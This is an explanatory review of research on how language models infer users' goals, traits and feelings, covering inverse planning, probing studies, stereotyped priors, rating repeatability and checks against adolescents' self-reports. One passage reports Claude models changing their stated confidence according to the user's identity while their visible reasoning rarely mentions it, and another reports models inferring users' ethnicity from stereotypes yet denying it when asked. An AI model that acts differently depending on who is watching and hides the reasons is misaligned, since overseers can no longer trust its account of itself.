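Researchers used Bayes' rule to model how people reason about goals well before anyone combined it with language models. The thesis *Bayesian Theory of Mind* treats people's judgments about others as inferences that assume others plan roughly rationally. Programs that work this way, by "inverse planning", calculate how someone with each possible goal would probably act and favour the goals that best predict what the person did.

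The calculation needs an assumption about how sensibly people act. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) uses a common one:

P(action | goal) is proportional to exp(−β × cost of reaching the goal by that action)

The number β is a "rationality parameter", which sets how reliably people take the efficient route to what they want. Suppose someone who wants Japanese food can take a corridor that gets them there in 2 steps or another that takes 5. If β is 1, they take the short one about 95% of the time. If β is 0.1, they take it only 57% of the time. Seeing someone in the short corridor is therefore good evidence that they want Japanese food if β is high, but weak evidence if it is low.

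Early programs also needed a researcher to list the possible goals and decide how common each one was. In *Language Models as Informative Goal Priors in a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Zhi-Xuan, Lunis and colleagues (2023) used a language model to supply these prior probabilities. Their one-page abstract reports that this was more useful than a simpler baseline but gives no figures.

A later experiment measured how closely this kind of reasoning matches people's. In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) asked 100 people to guess which word someone was spelling by stacking lettered blocks. If someone puts an "i" on top of "nk", the word might be "pink". If they then put a "t" on the "p", "pink" becomes improbable because the "t" is in the way. The researchers' program proposed words from common letter patterns and dropped those that made the moves look irrational.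 It scored 0.33 to 0.36 on a measure of overlap with people's guesses, where 1 is a perfect match. A version that considered every possible word scored 0.31, and one that used only letter patterns scored 0.30 to 0.32. These gaps are small, and the researchers had tuned the program to resemble the participants on the same measure. The experiment supports the general design, but the proposals came from a simple model of letter sequences, so it doesn't show that large language models are good at proposing goals.

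In *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a large language model read a description of a situation, such as a student looking for a food truck, and wrote a formal model of the surroundings and the person's possible goals. An inverse planning program then did the inference. Its results correlated substantially better with people's judgments than those of language models that answered directly, including OpenAI's o3. The results were significantly worse when the language model also did the inference.

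Ying and colleagues argue that this kind of reasoning has no "ground-truth" answer, so they compared the program with people. Agreement shows that the program guesses the way people do, but both could be wrong about the person they are judging.

Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham (2025), in *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning*, used the language model for more of the inference. It proposed the possible goals and estimated how likely the person's actions would be under each one, and ordinary arithmetic then turned these estimates into updated probabilities for the goals. In one test, a person choosing between three restaurants walks far enough to see that the Japanese one is closed, turns back and eats Chinese food. The best explanation is that they like Japanese food most and Chinese food second. This was one of 20 hypotheses that OpenAI's GPT-4o had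 written, each of which started with a probability of 5%. The combined method raised it to 48.4%. When GPT-4o answered directly, it gave this hypothesis only 1.2%, less than the 5% it would have had if the person's movements had been ignored.

The method also did well on an existing benchmark of 300 scenarios about people looking for objects in an apartment. It inferred 67.5% of the goals correctly, compared with 34.0% for GPT-4 alone and 74.0% for people.

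Another example shows why context matters to the likelihood. Carol wants to book a restaurant for her coworker Alice and has seen her choose food four times. Three times Alice ate something other than her favourites, for reasons such as illness or a lack of options. The combined method gave 37.1% of the probability to her true preferences, Thai and Indian food, while the language model alone gave them 4.7% and mostly inferred that she liked plain or comfort food. Almost anyone who is ill might choose plain food, so the choice is poor evidence of what they like. This was a single story in which another language model played Alice, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

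These results are encouraging, but they mostly concern the likelihood. Ying and colleagues gave every possible goal the same prior, as did Gelpí and colleagues in their main restaurant experiment. The language model chose which goals to list, but these experiments didn't test how well it estimates how common each goal is. The list matters a great deal because no evidence can raise the probability of a goal that isn't on it. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* describes a 2024 system that uses a language model to add and remove goals during a conversation, which should help. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model may still propose stereotyped goals.

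Likelihoods are also much easier to estimate for walking than for writing. A program can count the steps to a restaurant, but nobody knows how often people who want to feel safe mention backpack space.

### Could any goal explain the same behaviour?

Inverse planning works only if its assumptions about how people act are roughly right. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can supply these assumptions. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

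1. People's behaviour depends on what they want and on how they turn their wants into actions, including their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour.
2. Any goal can be made to fit any behaviour by choosing a suitable way of reasoning. Perhaps the charger's owner wants to get stranded and is hopeless at arranging it.
3. Watching for longer doesn't help. Even an observer who could predict everything the owner would ever do could still fit any goal to it.
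4. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. "The owner wants safety and acts sensibly" predicts exactly the same behaviour as "the owner wants danger and always does the opposite of what would bring it about", and the two are about equally simple. It may be simpler still to say that the owner wants nothing and just behaves this way.
5. A realistic account of a person is probably more complicated than these strange ones, because it has to describe that person's particular biases.

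So we can't infer someone's goals from behaviour alone, even if we prefer simple explanations. The second step is easy to prove. The fourth depends on a reasonable measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that describes the explanation. The fifth is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing to how intricate human biases are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

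This is a problem for Bayes' rule because we can't calculate the likelihood without assuming something about how people reason. The figures of 0.10 and 0.12 for the charger comment depend on the assumption that people buy and praise things that serve their goals. If the owner bought gadgets on impulse and praised whatever the box advertised, the two likelihoods would be equal, and the probability of safety would stay at 0.30. Written explanations have the same problem, since writing is also behaviour. To believe an owner who writes "I bought it to stay in touch", we have to assume that people usually know their reasons and report them honestly.

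Even so, people infer each other's goals all day and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone, and call these "normative assumptions". Language models learn from a huge amount of writing by people who share these assumptions, so the models have presumably picked up many of them. That would explain why a model doesn't suggest that the charger's owner hopes to get stranded.

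Fairly modest assumptions can also contribute a lot to a guess. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) assumed that people plan with limited effort and change their plans as they go. This let their program infer people's goals accurately even when their actions failed or they had to backtrack.

The reply is convincing for everyday cases, but not everyone shares the same assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A model that had learned mostly from American writing might misjudge an Indian customer yet still sound sensible to an American designer.

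### What models represent about their users

If a model draws on assumptions about the kind of person who is writing, researchers may be able to find those assumptions inside it. They often use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts something about the user, such as their age, from the numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. This evidence is indirect because most of the studies are about demographic traits, not goals.

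High probe scores are hard to interpret. In a 2024 talk, Viegas gave the example of a probe that classifies a user as wealthy after the user writes "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" The probe may be detecting the model's representation of the user, or only its representation of the words "Rolls-Royce".

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, ran the kind of baseline that the charger study lacked. Published probes, which read a language model's internal activations, had predicted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. A classifier that only counted short sequences of words in the conversations got 0.92 to 0.98. The conversations were role-plays designed to reveal these traits, so counting words was enough to predict them. Garg concludes that the published scores don't show whether the model represents its users.

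The same test supports some other claims about what models represent. Letter patterns in the names of places around the world partly predicted where those places are, but probes recovered 63% to 77% of what the letter patterns left unexplained.

In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used real conversations rather than role-plays, along with prompts that try to get around a model's safety rules. They asked three fairly small models multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 attributes such as income, education and emotional state. They then compressed each model's internal state into 128 numbers and inserted them into a copy of the model that hadn't seen the conversation. They trained this process until the copy's answers were similar to the original model's, so the numbers had to contain what the model had inferred about the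 user.

The lists for different users were very similar. Holmov and colleagues estimate that only about 20% of the representation was specific to the user. The rest described a "default user" who was male, European, middle-income, apolitical, emotionally neutral and well-intentioned. This default resembles a prior, since the model applies it to everyone until the conversation provides evidence against it.

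The 20% describes how much the lists differ, so it does not mean that 80% of any guess comes from the prior. A small difference can change an answer completely, as the remark about getting stranded did. The models were confident only about the default user's good intentions, and the default probably reflects the conversations that the researchers chose. The study measured what the models inferred about users, not whether those inferences were right.

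Changing the list changed the models' behavior, which is better evidence than a probe score alone. In Meta's Llama 3.1, these edits switched the model's answer about the user to the intended one 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. In one example, lowering the user's inferred income led to cheaper travel recommendations, though the user's words stayed the same. However, the edits also changed answers about other attributes 37% of the time.

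### When a stereotype supplies the answer

A model's guess about which group someone belongs to can change its prior, and therefore its guess about their goals. Suppose a model decides that the charger's owner is a young woman travelling alone, and assumes that 60% of such buyers mainly want to feel safe. With the same comment and likelihoods, the probability that the owner mainly wants to feel safe is now 0.072 / 0.112, or 0.64, instead of 0.34. The new prior has changed the model's best guess from being organised to feeling safe. The comment contributed no more than before, although the new guess might look like a more perceptive reading of it.

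Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, showed how easily models guess a user's group. They simulated 14,000 conversations in which users asked three models for advice about food, drinks, hobbies or their own character. Some topics fitted a stereotype, such as miso soup for Asian users. A probe on Google's Gemma 2 classified the user as Asian in 7.4% of conversations with neutral topics and 98.8% of those with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

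Some change in the guess is reasonable, because several weak clues that point the same way can add up to strong evidence. But a user's own statement should outweigh a weak clue such as liking miso soup, and it often didn't. When users stated their gender and then brought up topics associated with another gender, the probe on Llama assigned them the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time.

These percentages may exaggerate the effect. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained their probes on introductions in which users stated their group or gave no information about it. Holmov and colleagues found that probes trained on similar explicit cues scored about 0.99 on other cues of that kind, but only about 0.4 at recovering what models inferred from natural conversations. But the effect appeared in what the models wrote as well. When a user who had discussed stereotypically Asian topics asked for a story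 about a festival from their culture, Llama's story included Korean street food and K-pop.

Asking the models directly would have revealed almost none of this. When users asked questions such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of answers, even when the probes' readings had changed greatly.

Newer and much more capable models also respond to who the user is without mentioning it. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude models 280 user identities on tasks unrelated to the user. When the user was a prominent figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 reported 1.4 percentage points less confidence that it would act as it had said. Made-up people at the same organisations had a smaller effect in the same direction, so the affiliation seems to matter even without a famous name. These average effects are small,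 and the models' visible reasoning explicitly mentioned the user in only 0.84% of trials. A model's explanation of why it inferred a goal could likewise leave out the group it had assumed the user belonged to.

A better way to find the source of a guess is to change what the model reads. Researchers could first tell it only that someone bought a portable charger, then add the buyer's comment about it, and then add the buyer's age or gender. If adding the comment barely changes the guess but adding the gender produces a different one, the guess didn't come from what the buyer wrote.

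## Does a model give the same reading twice, and do different models agree?

Changing what a model reads can show what its guess depends on, but only if the model gives the same guess when it reads the same text again. Suppose a model answers that the charger's owner wants to be organised, then switches to safety when the prompt adds that the owner is a woman. If the model also switches half the time when it rereads the original comment, we can't attribute the switch to the added gender. Zhu and colleagues ran each method only once on each comment, so their study can't show how often the guesses would have changed on a repeat run.

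### Scoring the same calls four times

*Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?* (Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska, 2026) tested whether models give the same scores when they rate the same call-centre recordings repeatedly. The recordings were 15 calls between customers and consultants, 52 minutes in total, divided into 552 segments. Three models that accept audio (OpenAI's GPT-4o audio and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash) received each recording with an accurate transcript and scored every segment four times. The temperature was 0.3, which allows a little randomness.

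The models produced 213 measures, from word counts to estimates of the customer's emotions and personality. Only 31 met the researchers' criterion of a single-run intraclass correlation of at least 0.90 in all three models. This criterion measures repeatability, and the study didn't test whether the emotion estimates were valid, since nobody asked the customers how they had felt.

The intraclass correlation compares two kinds of variation: lasting differences between segments, and random differences between repeated readings of the same segment. It is close to 1 when nearly all the variation is between segments. The paper calculates it from two mean squares. The between-segment mean square, MSB, reflects how far apart the segments' average scores are, and the within-segment mean square, MSW, reflects how far apart the repeated scores for one segment are. With k runs, the formulas are:

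Single run: (MSB − MSW) / (MSB + (k − 1) × MSW)

Average of k runs: (MSB − MSW) / MSB

Suppose a model scores each segment for frustration four times, and the mean square between segments (MSB) is 1.2 and the mean square within segments (MSW) is 0.4. The intraclass correlation for one run is (1.2 − 0.4) / (1.2 + 3 × 0.4) = 0.8 / 2.4, or 0.33. For the average of four runs, it is 0.8 / 1.2, or 0.67.

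The improvement comes from reducing the random variance, which is 0.4 for a single reading. The variance of the lasting differences is (1.2 − 0.4) / 4 = 0.2, so they account for one third of the variance in a single reading, and noise accounts for the other two thirds. Averaging four runs divides the noise variance by four, to 0.1, and leaves the 0.2 unchanged. Lasting differences then account for 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 of the variance.

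### A mislabelled formula

Krzemińska and colleagues call the single-run formula ICC(3,1) and cite Shrout and Fleiss's *Intraclass Correlations* (1979), but that article gives the formula for ICC(1,1). ICC(3,1) uses the residual mean square, which is the within-segment variation that remains after removing differences between judges' average scores.

The choice of ICC can change the result a great deal. In an example from Shrout and Fleiss, four judges rate six targets, and some judges are much harsher than others. ICC(1,1) is 0.17 because it includes differences in harshness as error, while ICC(3,1) is 0.71 because it excludes them.

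In the call-centre study, though, the four "judges" are four runs of one model, and there is no obvious reason why the third run should give consistently lower scores than the second. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) show in *Intraclass correlation* that the different versions of the statistic give nearly the same value when there are no such systematic differences. The mistake therefore probably made little difference to the results, whichever formula the researchers' software used.

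### Intention, affect and personalization

Repeatability varied a lot between types of measure. These are the average single-run correlations for five of the ten types:

| Type of measure | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| Affect | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.78 |
| Personalization | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Engagement | 0.67 | 0.99 | 0.84 |
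| Cognitive style | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The GPT-4o column is doubtful because the paper contradicts itself. The summary gives an average of 0.88 for personalization, while the list of individual measures puts nearly all of them at about 0.999. Gemini 2.5 Flash also got a surprising perfect 1 on all 15 measures of how well the consultant's answers suited the conversation, although its emotion readings varied a lot from run to run. The researchers had turned off caching, which would have returned stored answers, and the paper doesn't explain the perfect scores. If something else caused the software to reuse answers, even 31 may be too many.

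The intention measures scored high, but they have little to do with unstated goals. One detects whether the speaker has stated a purpose, partly by looking for phrases such as "I want to" and "I need". Others estimate how well the consultant's replies fit that purpose. These tasks are closer to finding a do-goal in the text than to inferring a be-goal. The group also includes a score for the customer's frustration, which takes more interpretation. Its correlation was only 0.55 in Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.66 in GPT-4o.

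The low averages for affect understate how consistently the models rated valence, which is how positive or negative the speaker's emotion is. The correlations for valence were 0.88, 0.91 and 0.93 in the three models, and only the 0.88 fell just below the cutoff. The averages are low because many of the measures in this group are acoustic, such as pitch and small irregularities in the voice, and the models estimated those inconsistently.

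Readings of the *change* in valence since the previous turn, however, agreed poorly, with correlations of 0.05, −0.03 and 0.25. (A correlation near zero means that two readings of one segment differ about as much as readings of two different segments.) Some of this disagreement is expected, because a change is the difference between two readings and contains the errors of both. If each reading of valence has a reliability of 0.9, and the valence of one turn has a correlation of 0.8 with that of the next, the reliability of the change is (0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8), or 0.5. The actual correlations were lower still, perhaps because the models didn't work out the change in the same way each time. This is a problem for a company that wants to know when a customer starts to get angry.

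The personalization measures are mostly estimates of the customer's "Big Five" personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). In Gemini 2.0 Flash, 12 of the 13 measures had a correlation of at least 0.90 between repeated runs. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, only 4 of 12 did. The correlation fell from 0.998 to 0.72 for extraversion, and from 0.96 to 0.56 for how effectively the consultant had personalised the conversation. Averaging four runs hid most of the decline, and the group averages were then 0.99 for the older model and 0.95 for the newer one.

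The older model's correlations may have been inflated. The researchers told the models to enter −1 for every personality trait when the consultant was speaking, and the paper doesn't mention removing these entries before calculating the correlations. For example, if half the segments belong to consultants and always get −1, while every customer gets about 0.5 with random variation (standard deviation 0.1), the intraclass correlation is about 0.99. The gap between −1 and 0.5 is so much larger than the random variation that the correlation is high even though the model hasn't told any customers apart.

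The fall may have occurred because Gemini 2.5 Flash rated customers' personalities less consistently, or because it sometimes scored a consultant instead of entering −1. The published figures don't separate the two explanations.

### Why readings of famous people repeat so well

Cao and Kosinski got far more consistent readings from GPT-4 in *Large language models and humans converge in judging public figures' personalities* (2024). They had the model rate 226 public figures on a ten-item personality questionnaire and repeated the procedure ten times. The single-run intraclass correlations for the five traits ranged from 0.95 to 0.98.

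Low randomness can't explain this, because the temperature was at its default of 1, higher than in the call-centre study. But the procedure was otherwise the same every time, and the task was simple. Each prompt gave one statement about a person, such as that they are extraverted and enthusiastic, and asked for a single number from 1 to 7. The researchers reset the model after each question. By contrast, the models in the call-centre study had to fill in long lists of measures from a few seconds of conversation.

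The people were also easier to tell apart. GPT-4 rated Mother Teresa and Audrey Hepburn among the most agreeable figures, and Osama bin Laden and Charles Manson among the least. A wide range like this raises the intraclass correlation even if the noise stays the same. With a variance of 2 between people and a noise variance of 0.08, the correlation is 2 / 2.08, or 0.96. If the people were ordinary callers with a variance of only 0.1 between them, the same noise would give a correlation of 0.1 / 0.18, or 0.56.

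Finally, GPT-4 didn't have to infer anything from a text. The prompt asked how far "most people" would agree with each statement, and the model's training data contained plenty of opinions about these celebrities. In *Large language models know how the personality of public figures is perceived*, published earlier in 2024, Cao and Kosinski had predicted the same public impressions from the numbers that GPT-3 uses to represent each person's name. A model can consistently report a reputation it has learned, but the charger's owner has no public reputation to report.

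### Different models reading the same needs

Evidence from song lyrics is closer to psychological needs. Smith, Ho and Laux (2026), in *A Repeated-Measurement Study for Cultural Analytics of English Song Lyrics*, had five models judge whether a song's narrator has high or low self-esteem and self-control, and whether the narrator seeks belonging and recognition. They started with 69,130 songs and planned three rounds of readings. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readings.

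| What the model looked for | Same model, three readings | Five models, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Self-esteem | 0.72 to 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Self-control | 0.65 to 0.76 | 0.48 |
| Seeking belonging | 0.58 to 0.78 | 0.44 |
| Seeking recognition | 0.47 to 0.68 | 0.42 |

A model's repeated readings agreed with each other more than different models' readings did. Testing only one model would therefore make its readings seem more settled than they are. Models agreed least on the two questions about what the narrator is seeking, which are the closest to questions about unstated goals.

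The raw percentages make agreement look much stronger. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini agreed about belonging in 80% of songs, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.34. Both models answered that most narrators seek belonging, so chance alone would have produced about 70% agreement.

All five models also had the same most common answer, which was low self-esteem, low self-control, seeking belonging and not seeking recognition. Many songs are about heartbreak, so this answer may often be right. But it could also be a shared default, like the "default user" that Holmov and colleagues found, in which case some of the agreement between models comes from that default rather than from the individual songs.

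The study is less useful for ranking the models, because the researchers lost much of the third round of readings. The repeatability figures cover 55,982 songs for GPT-4o-mini but only 1,454 for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini also produced most of its third readings in 2026, over a year after the first two, using the same model version.

### New wording and new models

In everyday use, people don't repeat a prompt word for word. Studies of other labelling tasks give indirect evidence of how much the wording matters. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) tested several versions of one prompt that were meant to be equivalent. Replacing words with synonyms changed the result by about 3 percentage points, which could have been chance. Turning verbs into nouns changed it by 16.5 points, and the version with rearranged clauses differed from the other versions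 by 8 to 28 points. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) also found substantial disagreement between prompts with the same meaning in both models it tested.

A model could give the same answer every time it gets the same question and still change its answer when a colleague rewords the question. If it answers "security" to "What does this customer need?" and "competence" to "Which needs does this customer have?", neither answer is a stable fact about the customer, no matter how often the model repeats it.

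Some of this instability can help identify ambiguous texts. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 64 versions of a prompt, made by combining six components in different ways. The versions generally disagreed more on texts that human readers also disagreed about, though the pattern varied between models. This suggests an easy check for a researcher with thousands of reviews, who could ask about each one in several wordings and treat those with scattered answers as ambiguous.

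Model updates are harder to deal with because the old model may no longer be available. Krzemińska and colleagues checked whether the models also gave similar values on the 31 measures that had passed their test. They called agreement on a numerical measure "near-ideal" if the values typically differed by no more than 5% of the measure's range. Only 9 of the 31 measures had near-ideal agreement for every pair of models.

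Gemini 2.0 Flash agreed more often with a competitor's model, GPT-4o audio, than with its own successor. It had near-ideal agreement with GPT-4o audio on 19 measures. Its agreement with its successor was near-ideal on 9 measures and unacceptable on 7. The study tested only one such update, and newer models have since replaced all three, but the results give no reason to assume that an update will leave a measure unchanged.

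An update can also cause problems without changing how customers rank. The *icc* page of the manual for Stata, a statistics program, gives an example in which one rater scores three targets 2, 4 and 6 and another scores them 4, 6 and 8. The intraclass correlation is 1 if only consistency counts and 0.67 if the scores have to match. Suppose these are frustration scores from an old and a new model, and the company offers a refund at a score of 6 or higher. One customer would get a refund under the old model and two would under the new one.

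### What averaging can and can't fix

Averaging several runs is the obvious remedy for random variation. The manual page also gives the Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of an average from that of a single reading:

Reliability of m readings = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of one reading. The frustration score has an r of 0.33, so four readings together have a reliability of 0.67, and reaching 0.90 would take 18 readings.

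Averaging more readings doesn't remove an error that is the same every time. If a customer whose frustration is really 7 out of 10 complains politely, a model that tends to mistake politeness for calm might give 3, 4, 5 and 4 in four runs, which average 4. A thousand runs would also average about 4, and the tiny random error in that average would make the wrong answer look very precise.

In the call-centre results, too, averaging four runs made each model's readings more stable, but different models still often gave different values. The number of measures that reached 0.90 in all three models rose from 31 to 89. Only 19 of those 89 (21%) had near-ideal agreement between every pair of models, compared with 9 of 31 (29%) for single runs.

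Cao and Kosinski suggest adding the judgments of other language models to reduce the biases from any one model's training data. This helps to the extent that the models make different mistakes. If five equally accurate models have errors that correlate at 0.5, averaging their judgments reduces the error variance by 40% compared with a single model, and no number of such models can reduce it by more than half. Models trained on much the same writing may well share many of their errors, including the one about polite customers.

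### Acting on one reading

A system might alert a supervisor during a live call whenever a segment's frustration score is in the top tenth. If the scores follow a bell curve and have a single-run correlation of 0.33, only about 23% of the segments that trigger an alert would do so again on a second run. Even at 0.90, the cutoff that most measures failed to reach, only about 69% would. An alert depends on whether one score crosses the alert threshold, while the correlation describes consistency across the whole range of scores.

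Krzemińska and colleagues therefore advise against using unstable measures to adapt a conversation in real time, and consider averaging better suited to later analysis. However, a company could run the model four times in parallel and get the average almost as quickly as a single score. It would have to pay for four runs, but it could also hold back the alert when the scores disagreed. That would prevent many random alerts, though it wouldn't help the polite customer, whose four scores are all too low.

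An unstable measure can still be useful for analysing calls after they end. When a company compares how much two scripts annoy customers, random errors largely cancel out over thousands of calls, so even a correlation of 0.33 may be good enough. But errors that affect some customers more than others don't cancel out. If customers who hear one script tend to complain more politely, that script will seem less annoying than it is, however many calls the company analyses.

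## Do the inferences match what people say about themselves?

A model that gives a caller the same frustration score four times may still be wrong about how frustrated the caller felt. The obvious check is to ask the person. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) had 80 adolescents answer eight questionnaires and tested whether language models could predict the scores from the adolescents' private Instagram messages. The predictions were somewhat related to what the adolescents reported about discrimination and conversations on mental health, but almost unrelated to what they reported about belonging, the closest of the eight topics to a psychological need.

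### Predicting questionnaires from private messages

The adolescents were 12 to 18 years old and had a history of depression or of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They donated archives containing about 2.4 million messages, but the models received only those from the 30 days before each questionnaire, because the questions covered the past month. To protect the adolescents and their friends, the researchers never looked at the messages. They ran ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own secure computers. They therefore couldn't use the leading closed models, which run only on their developers' servers.

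A month of messages contains a lot of chat unrelated to any questionnaire, so the researchers tried two ways of assembling the evidence. In the first, a program ranked each adolescent's conversations by number of messages, recency and the share the adolescent had written. The model took notes on the top 25, with quotations, counts and dates, and merged the notes into a summary.

The second way was retrieval, in which software cut the messages into short passages and searched for the ones most relevant to each question. Teenagers don't phrase their messages the way a questionnaire does, so searching for a question's exact wording can miss the best evidence. In the improved version, the model first worked out how an experience might come up in a chat. For a question about sleep, it might search for messages in which someone can't sleep because they keep doing something.

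Ding and colleagues repeated each prediction five times, took the median, and compared it with the adolescent's own score in several ways, including these four:

- Score closeness is 100% minus the size of the miss as a share of the scale. On a scale from 1 to 5, a miss of half a point gives 87.5%.
- Same-band accuracy is how often the predicted and reported scores fall in the same quarter of the scale.
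- Correlation measures how well the predictions tell people apart.
- The spread ratio is the standard deviation of the predicted scores divided by that of the reported scores. Below 1, the predictions differ from each other less than the people do.

These are the results for the improved retrieval method:

| Questionnaire | Closeness | Same band | Correlation | Spread ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
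| Hostility or exclusion by peers | 91.6% | 90.4% | 0.27 | 1.10 |
| Communication about mental health | 82.0% | 50.7% | 0.38 | 0.92 |
| Discrimination | 87.2% | 61.0% | 0.31 | 0.95 |
| Support from friends | 69.4% | 26.1% | −0.22 | 0.58 |
| Problematic internet use | 74.0% | 35.8% | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| Sleep disturbance | 73.9% | 29.5% | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| Comparing oneself with others | 83.3% | 51.4% | −0.14 | 0.45 |
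| Belonging | 76.1% | 30.6% | 0.05 | 0.50 |

The first three questionnaires ask about things that can happen in a message, such as a friend sending an insult or confiding thoughts of self-harm, so a model can find them in the text. The other five depend more on how the adolescent saw things. With about 80 people, a correlation between −0.22 and 0.22 could easily arise by chance, so the negative correlations show that the models had little success but are only weak evidence that their inferences ran opposite to the adolescents' answers.

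Better searching helped with the first group but not the second. The improved method raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.38 for communication about mental health and from 0.12 to 0.31 for discrimination, compared with searching for the questionnaire's own words. For support from friends, the correlation fell from −0.16 to −0.22, so failing to find the right messages was probably not the only problem there.

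### Close scores that don't tell people apart

For the questionnaire on comparing oneself with others, closeness was 83.3%, meaning that predictions typically missed by about 0.67 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Despite this closeness, adolescents who reported more comparison got, if anything, slightly lower predictions.

A model's predictions can be close to people's reported scores and still rank the people in the wrong order. Suppose five adolescents report scores of 2.4, 2.8, 3.2, 3.6 and 4.0, and a model predicts 3.4, 3.2, 3.2, 3.2 and 3.0. The average error is 0.56 points, so the closeness is 86%. But the model gave its highest score to the person who compares least and its lowest to the person who compares most, and the correlation is −0.89. Someone who guessed 3.2 for everybody, without reading any messages, would have a closeness of 88%.

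The models look less accurate when measured by how often they predicted a person's exact answer to a question. On social comparison questions, which have five options, they were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. On belonging questions, which have seven options, they were right 15.9% of the time, compared with 14.3%.

The models got 84.6% of the yes-or-no questions about discrimination right, but always answering "no" might have been just as accurate. The correlation of 0.31 is better evidence that the models learned something about individuals.

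Ding and colleagues don't report how a flat guess would have done, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Suppose a reader gives every adolescent the group's average score. The average squared error of this guess is the variance of the reported scores. As a multiple of that variance, the average squared error of the models' predictions is at least

1 + k² − 2rk

where k is the spread ratio and r is the correlation. (It is larger if the predictions are too high or too low overall.) For communication about mental health, this gives 1 + 0.92² − 2 × 0.38 × 0.92, or about 1.15. So even for the questionnaire with the highest correlation, the models' squared error was about 15% larger than that of a flat guess. The figure for social comparison is 1.33, and it is above 1 for all eight questionnaires. The estimate is rough because the published figures combine ten models, and the flat guess has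 an advantage because the models didn't know the group's average. But anyone with a few dozen completed questionnaires would know it.

The predictions about mental-health communication still contain more information than guessing the same score for everyone, but they are too extreme for the strength of the evidence. With a correlation of 0.38, the squared error is smallest when the predictions are spread 0.38 times as widely as the real scores. It is then 1 − 0.38², or 0.86, times the error from guessing the average for everyone. A researcher could get most of this improvement by pulling each prediction toward the average.

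Narrowed predictions are therefore sometimes appropriate. As Bayes' rule implies, a reader with weak evidence should predict close to the average. For social comparison, the correlation was no better than zero, so even a spread ratio of 0.45 was too wide for predicting individuals. But the same ratio was too narrow for studying how much adolescents differ from each other, because the predicted scores would show less than half of the real spread.

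### From "support was offered" to "the person felt supported"

Ding and colleagues also examined 204 reasoning traces, the text these models write before they answer. Half came from predictions with small errors and half from predictions with large ones. Another model first replaced private quotations with short descriptions, such as "self-harm mention", and the researchers then labelled each sentence's function.

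Offers of emotional support made up 32.1% of the evidence the models cited about support from friends. In one trace, a model found friends who listened, replied kindly and gave practical help, and it predicted 3.8 out of 4 for an adolescent who had reported 0. A model also made the opposite mistake, dismissing several supportive exchanges, some because the adolescent was the one giving support, and predicting 0 for someone who had reported 3.2.

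Ding and colleagues conclude that the models treated support that friends offered as support that the adolescent felt. They add that people may get more supportive messages because they are in more trouble, which could help explain the negative correlation.

Their conclusion is plausible, but this questionnaire is an awkward example of it because most of its questions are about what friends did. One asks how often a friend or follower wrote to help the adolescent through a problem. Someone who answers "never" after a month of messages the model classified as helpful may have felt unsupported or forgotten the messages, or the model may have misclassified ordinary politeness as help.

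Belonging is a better example, since those questions ask directly about feeling close and connected to people on social media. Expressions of affection made up 45.7% of the evidence the models cited, but lonely people also send affectionate messages. One model predicted the maximum score of 7 from affectionate emojis and plenty of two-way conversation, when the adolescent had reported 2.

Some models also treated the lack of any mention of a problem as evidence that the person didn't have it. One found no signs that social media made an adolescent anxious or kept them from doing other things, so it predicted 0 for problematic internet use, but the adolescent had reported 3.33 out of 4. Few teenagers tell their friends that they feel withdrawal when they log off, so the absence of such a message should hardly change the estimate.

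Even the easier questionnaires required the models to keep track of who was involved. One model found several mentions of suicidal thoughts, mixed up the adolescent's own disclosures with replies to friends, and predicted 3.5 out of 4 for communication about mental health, when the adolescent had reported 0. In the more accurate traces, the models checked whether an insult was aimed at the adolescent or at somebody else.

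The examples are more convincing than the counts. Models explicitly inferred a feeling that the evidence didn't establish in 0.76% of sentences in the high-error traces and 0.69% in the low-error ones. If this step were the main cause of the large errors, we might expect a bigger difference. But a model can make the same inference without stating it, by going straight from a kind message to a high score.

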